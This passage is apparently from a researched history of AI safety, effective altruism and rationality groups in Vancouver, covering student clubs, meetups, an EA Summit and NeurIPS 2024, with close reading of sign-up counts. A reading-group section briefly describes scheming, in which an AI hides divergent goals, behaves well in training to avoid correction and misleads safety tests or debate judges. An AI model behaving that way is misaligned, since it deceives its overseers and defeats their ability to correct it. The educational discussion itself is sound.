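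One argument for a narrow group is honesty, because students should know what they are joining and Open Philanthropy was funding work on catastrophic risks. Another is that in a discussion of eight people, two who want to talk about extinction will rarely set the subject, and newcomers will take the majority's interests to be the group's purpose. The organisers polled in 2024 voted 9 to 0.5 for naming catastrophic or existential risk in advertising, but 8 to 3.5 against being so frank in their outreach that they sounded "doomy". Their support for naming the risk is not surprising, since they already ran groups concerned with catastrophe. By early 2025 Thorsteinson was recommending small gatherings of well-informed people over large events, because he thought AI might soon replace human safety researchers and leave little time to train beginners.

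A broad group can reach people who would be put off by talk of extinction. In a reply to *AI Safety University Organizing*, an organiser from the University of Buenos Aires said that the group there had initially presented its course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society, and had introduced catastrophic risks gradually through the readings. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular. Present harms also deserve attention for their own sake, so effort spent on a student who goes on to work on them is not wasted. Another benefit of a mixed group is that people who fear extinction have to defend their view to people who doubt it.

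The gradual approach is risky if the organisers have already decided where they want people to end up, because members who notice may feel tricked. Critics already accuse effective altruism of a bait and switch. UBC AI Safety did at least state its emphasis openly, but many members seem to have noticed only the welcome.

The better choice depends on the goal. A broad definition probably helped Lucy and Josh become visible on campus, as they believe. It was less useful for finding one to three committed students, for which a dozen people who knew what they had come for might have worked as well as fifty. A campus could also have two groups. The 2024 poll came out 8 to 0.5 in favour of working with an AI ethics club where one exists, although the organisers warned against running a joint introductory course if the two clubs had very different aims.

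### Rooms and successors

After a year of struggling to book rooms for an unregistered group, the founders advise others to secure good venues early, if necessary by befriending professors, graduate students or the managers of student residences. EA UBC was a recognised club in 2018, but no student had time to do the bookings. For a group that meets several times a week, filling in a few forms to register at the start of the year would probably have been less trouble.

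Both founders were graduating and knew from the first week that they would need successors, but they still found it hard to recruit them. The team's growth helped. When Lucy left for London, the others put one person in charge of each programme, and most of these leads needed little supervision. In his early 2025 guide, Thorsteinson argued that finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group, and recommended giving likely candidates more responsibility well before the handover. He also wanted every leader to document the job, including passwords and past failures.

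The new leaders planned to add a project to every course, list the skills that research programmes look for, and hold monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work on AI safety. UBC AI Safety was still holding sessions in early 2026, including the one on Grok.

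## Event listings since 2021 and the NeurIPS 2024 gatherings

Lucy and Josh's retrospective seems to be the only published history of the Vancouver groups that goes beyond 2019. Most of the evidence for later years comes from event listings, which give dates, subjects and sometimes the number of guests.

The newer listings are mostly on Luma, a registration website that labels its guest counts "Going" and later "Went". According to Luma's *Managing Your Guest List*, a help page for hosts, "Going" covers every guest the host has approved, including people who never check in. The page for UBC AI Safety's October 2024 social still read "60 Going" after the event, so "Went" is probably the same count relabelled. All the Luma numbers are therefore best treated as sign-ups.

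### ACX and rationality meetups

In 2021 Scott Alexander asked his readers to organise outdoor meetups, and volunteers in 170 cities agreed. *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) lists Tom Ash as the host of Vancouver's, planned for Sunday 26 September under the covered area at Trout Lake in the east of the city. For the 2022 meetup Ash chose Guelph Park, better known as Dude Chilling Park, and offered attendees a sushi lunch. He asked people to request lunch on Facebook so that he could estimate numbers. He also directed them to a Facebook group for rationality, another for effective altruism, and a Meetup page for both. Nobody seems to have published a headcount for either meetup.

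A gathering held in a park one afternoon a year does not amount to a group, especially as Alexander does most of the publicity and the host mainly has to turn up with a sign. By late August 2024, however, a Vancouver Rationality group had its own pages on Meetup and LessWrong, and a new organiser was hosting the autumn ACX gathering in the same park. The group's regular meetings grew out of one of these gatherings, where the organisers say people were overwhelmingly in favour of meeting more often. People who have just attended a meetup are the most likely to want another, so this is weak evidence of how many kept coming.

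As an experiment, the organisers assigned a reading, Alexander's 2017 essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons". He argues that reasoned debate is slow and often fails but, unlike rhetoric and force, works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Rhetoric helps whichever side is better at it. He therefore expects people who keep arguing in good faith to drift towards the truth, even if hardly anyone changes their mind in a single conversation.

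The organisers sent out questions beforehand. They asked people to recall a deeply held belief they had changed, either very quickly or over months or years, and what had changed it. They also asked whether people had ever held on to a belief as evidence mounted against it, and whether their reasons were emotional, social or intellectual. The last question was about habits that help people stay open-minded.

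This format looks better suited to a casual group than that of the 2013 session on politics, where several people had not done the reading and two or three did most of the talking. Someone who had skipped Alexander's essay could still answer a question about their own life, and the questions gave quieter people something to prepare. The organisers also did not need a speaker. Nobody wrote up the evening, so it is unknown whether it went well.

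In July 2025 two friends invited people to Jericho Beach to discuss rationalist, transhumanist and futurist ideas over pizza. They linked to a WhatsApp group and did not mention the existing Meetup page, so they may have been starting a separate group. Jericho Beach is on the west side of the city, while the ACX meetups with a known venue have all been on the east side, a long trip from UBC.

The spring 2026 ACX meetup was scheduled for a bar near Dude Chilling Park. The page for *YVR ACX SPRING MeetUP!* showed 16 sign-ups before the event. Attendance could have been higher, because Alexander tells readers of his blog that they need not register, or lower, because some of the 16 probably stayed at home. In *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026*, the organiser in Sydney put usual attendance there at 10 to 30. A listing does not guarantee attendance, since the organiser in Baghdad had tried to host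 several meetups and nobody had come.

Sixteen is also the top of the range that Gaensbauer gave for a big rationality meetup in 2014. If most of the 16 came, the gathering was about as large as a big meetup twelve years earlier. The group may have had fewer regular members than that, since the spring meetup is meant for newcomers and people who rarely come. No Vancouver listing for Alexander's autumn 2026 round has turned up, though the regular group may have kept meeting without one.

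### EA UBC and the EA Summit

EA UBC had restarted by 2024, when Lucy and Josh went to the club to find people to help them run UBC AI Safety. Nobody seems to have explained publicly who revived it or how they found the student organisers it had lacked in 2018. The club's page on the effective altruism movement's forum, under the name Effective Altruism University of British Columbia, lists three past events. At least one was on campus, and one was at a restaurant on Main Street, several kilometres away. The club has probably held many more, because it announces its events on Discord.

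By March 2025 the city's effective altruists were planning a larger event. In *Announcing the Vancouver Forum for Effective Altruism*, MacLean (2025) invited people to a dinner on Friday 4 April and a Saturday of career workshops, networking and talks by local effective altruists. Rethink Charity, which began as .impact, was apparently involved, since a commenter thanked it along with MacLean. The announcement left only sixteen days to sell tickets. Another commenter recommended setting a deadline, because most applications for courses they had run arrived on the last day.

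It is unclear whether the April event happened. In July MacLean added a note to the announcement saying that an EA Summit was going ahead in September, and a new invitation addressed people who had "heard whispers" of a summit earlier in the year. Like the Forum, the Summit had a Friday dinner and a full Saturday. The organisers most likely postponed the Forum and enlarged it, though they could also have held a smaller dinner in April.

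This time they sold tickets for more than seven weeks, with a final deadline on 15 September. They marked the cheapest tickets as sold out on 23 July and the early-bird tickets as sold out on 31 August. Early-bird sales were due to end that day anyway, so the second "sold out" may only mean that the offer had expired, not that demand was strong.

The EA Summit was to begin with four hours of dinner and discussion on 19 September in the Odd Fellows Hall, a century-old community building. Saturday's programme ran from nine to five, with talks, workshops and vegan food. The organisers also encouraged people to arrange one-to-one conversations through an app, and thought many would find these conversations the most rewarding part.

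A month beforehand, MacLean (2025) listed nine talks in *Speakers Announced* and promised more. Three were about animal welfare and two were about global health, including one by a speaker from Rethink Charity's foundation on how GiveWell estimates charities' cost-effectiveness. Another two were about global catastrophes, one on a possible worldwide food shortage caused by climate change and one on the overlap between AI and biosecurity.

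The remaining two talks were on AI safety. A speaker from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, was to describe trends in the field and where they might lead. A speaker from AI Governance & Safety Canada was to discuss "red lines", limits that no AI developer should cross. Counting the biosecurity talk, AI took up about a third of the announced programme. AI had a much firmer place than in 2016, when the city's effective altruists had only a plan for some workshops. But animal welfare had as many talks, and this programme does not fit the critics' claim that AI has displaced the movement's older causes. The talks may have changed after the announcement.

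To reach beyond the region's existing effective altruists, the organisers invited newcomers, students, people well into their careers and "curious generalists" in *Effective Altruism Summit Vancouver* (2025), a notice on LessWrong. MacLean (2025), in *Last Chance for Tickets to the EA Summit Vancouver*, called the summit the first effective altruism event of this scale in the city. That is plausible, since the earlier gatherings on record were mostly meetups, talks and dinners. But no attendance figure or retrospective seems to be public, and even high attendance would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people had travelled from Seattle or further away. There is no sign of a second summit in 2026.

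### UBC AI Safety under new leaders

UBC AI Safety's new leaders began the 2025–26 academic year much as the founders had begun theirs. The group's *Fall Launch Social*, probably held in September 2025, had 46 sign-ups. The organisers hoped to attract students from philosophy, mathematics and political science as well as computer science. The *Term Social* on 23 October had 42 sign-ups and brought together people from the group's programmes for food, debates and conversation.

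The equivalent October social a year earlier had 60 sign-ups, about 30% more than the 46 this time. The drop may not mean much, because sign-ups for one evening can depend on publicity and on what else is happening that week. The founders recalled that more than 50 people attended their launch party, but attendance is not comparable with sign-ups. The group had at least survived the loss of its first leaders, unlike EA UBC in 2018.

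Britton Helfert co-hosted the new fortnightly group for technical papers, which had 15 sign-ups for its first session on 24 September. UBC AI Safety used the evening to survey the field and let participants help decide how the sessions should work. The organisers provided dinner from the second session on.

That second session was about scheming, in which an AI system hides that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Such a system might behave well during training so that its developers would not change it, then act differently once it had more freedom, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence that it was safe. UBC AI Safety asked participants to spend half an hour beforehand on a summary of a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which covers the arguments for and against expecting scheming. At the session they looked at papers on whether language models actually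 scheme.

The next three subjects all relate to that problem. At the third session, UBC AI Safety compared ways of testing model safety. A scheming model could try to pass such tests, which is one reason to study its internal workings. For the fourth session, on mechanistic interpretability, the group asked whether the methods would work on larger models and how much understanding would be "enough".

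The fifth session was about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model that is more capable than its supervisor. One proposed method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. The method fails if a model is good enough at misleading the judge. UBC AI Safety asked participants to examine the theory behind debate and several similar proposals.

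Sign-ups for the five sessions were 15, 11, 5, 9 and 7. The early drop is unsurprising, because a first meeting attracts people who only want to see what it is like. If the group kept to its fortnightly schedule, the third session was on 22 October, the evening before the term social, and some people may have chosen to go only to the social. The organisers postponed the fourth session to 14 November, so some of the nine may have signed up for the original date and been unable to attend the new one.

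The five numbers add up to 47, but they could represent anywhere from 15 people, with a core who kept returning, to 47 people who each came once. The public listings don't show how many people returned, and a count of repeat attendance would be more useful than another total. The listings also don't show whether anyone who attended an evening on AI scheming went on to do research.

Sign-ups for the policy reading group were just as uneven. The third session of the autumn, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (UBC AI Safety, 2025), covered tariffs, supply chains and industrial policy and had 14 sign-ups. The sixth, *Governing AI Beyond the West* (UBC AI Safety, 2025), covered regulation in Africa and Southeast Asia and had two. It probably fell near the end of term, when students were busy, and regulars may have stopped bothering to register.

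Other sessions, at least one of them in early 2026, had guest speakers from the university and were open to students and faculty. A master's student led the session on Grok, which had 14 sign-ups. In advertising it, UBC AI Safety cited an analysis that found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute at the peak. The questions for discussion were why the safeguards had failed, whether companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, and how governments in different countries had responded.

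UBC AI Safety's *Shaping & Diffusing AI Norms* had 11 sign-ups. The session was about how ideas for governing AI spread between universities, schools and government, and whose interests they leave out. At the group's *Electoral Misinformation in the Age of Generative AI*, a professor of history and public policy was to discuss foreign interference and whether campaigns should have to disclose their use of AI. That event had eight sign-ups while registration was still open, so the final number may have been higher.

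In the founders' year, the policy group drew about five people a session, and the one session with a known sign-up count had eight sign-ups. If roughly the same share turned up later, 14 sign-ups would mean about nine attendees. This is a guess from a single session, but it suggests that the better-attended evenings were somewhat larger than before. Guest speakers may have helped, though the session on trade did equally well with no guest listed.

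After a year of disagreement, the founders had narrowed the programmes to extreme risks, but their successors' policy group discussed image abuse, elections, trade and schools. The technical group concentrated on the problems that most concern people who fear a catastrophe. Students could therefore choose the discussion they wanted without arguing over the subject every week. The technical sessions averaged just over nine sign-ups and the four policy sessions with final counts averaged just over ten, so neither group was clearly more popular.

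No public listing shows what UBC AI Safety did in autumn 2026. The group may have stopped, or it may have announced its meetings only on Slack.

### NeurIPS 2024

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, brought thousands of researchers to Vancouver in December 2024. It gave local students an unusually good chance to meet people working on AI safety, but most safety-related events were organised by and for visitors.

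The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, held a social with 36 sign-ups. Some may have been UBC students, but the total doesn't show this, and the institute probably didn't need a local group to attract attendees during NeurIPS. The official programme included SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling research. Its organisers had held it in New Orleans the year before, when NeurIPS was there, so its presence in Vancouver isn't evidence of interest in the city.

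The Vancouver AI Community Meetup was local and much larger, with 151 people on its guest list. The listing put them under "Went", so this too is probably a count of sign-ups. The figure is more than three times that for UBC AI Safety's 2025 launch social, but the meetup belongs to a broader creative and technology scene. On BC + AI Events' page for an October 2026 evening, *Vancouver AI Community Meetup*, the hosts invited builders, artists, founders, public servants and "the beautifully confused" to compare notes and show their work. They also advertised a film club and a film festival. Some guests presumably worry about the dangers of AI, and the hosts encourage argument about the future, but not all 151 should be counted as people interested in AI safety.

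There is no record of EA Vancouver, EA UBC, the rationality group or UBC AI Safety organising a NeurIPS gathering. Lucy and Josh describe five major events from that academic year, including a talk given over Zoom, but do not connect any of them with the conference. They were in their first term as organisers and already had more than they could comfortably run, and the conference fell in the December exam season. Members could still have met visiting researchers informally or at events hosted by others.
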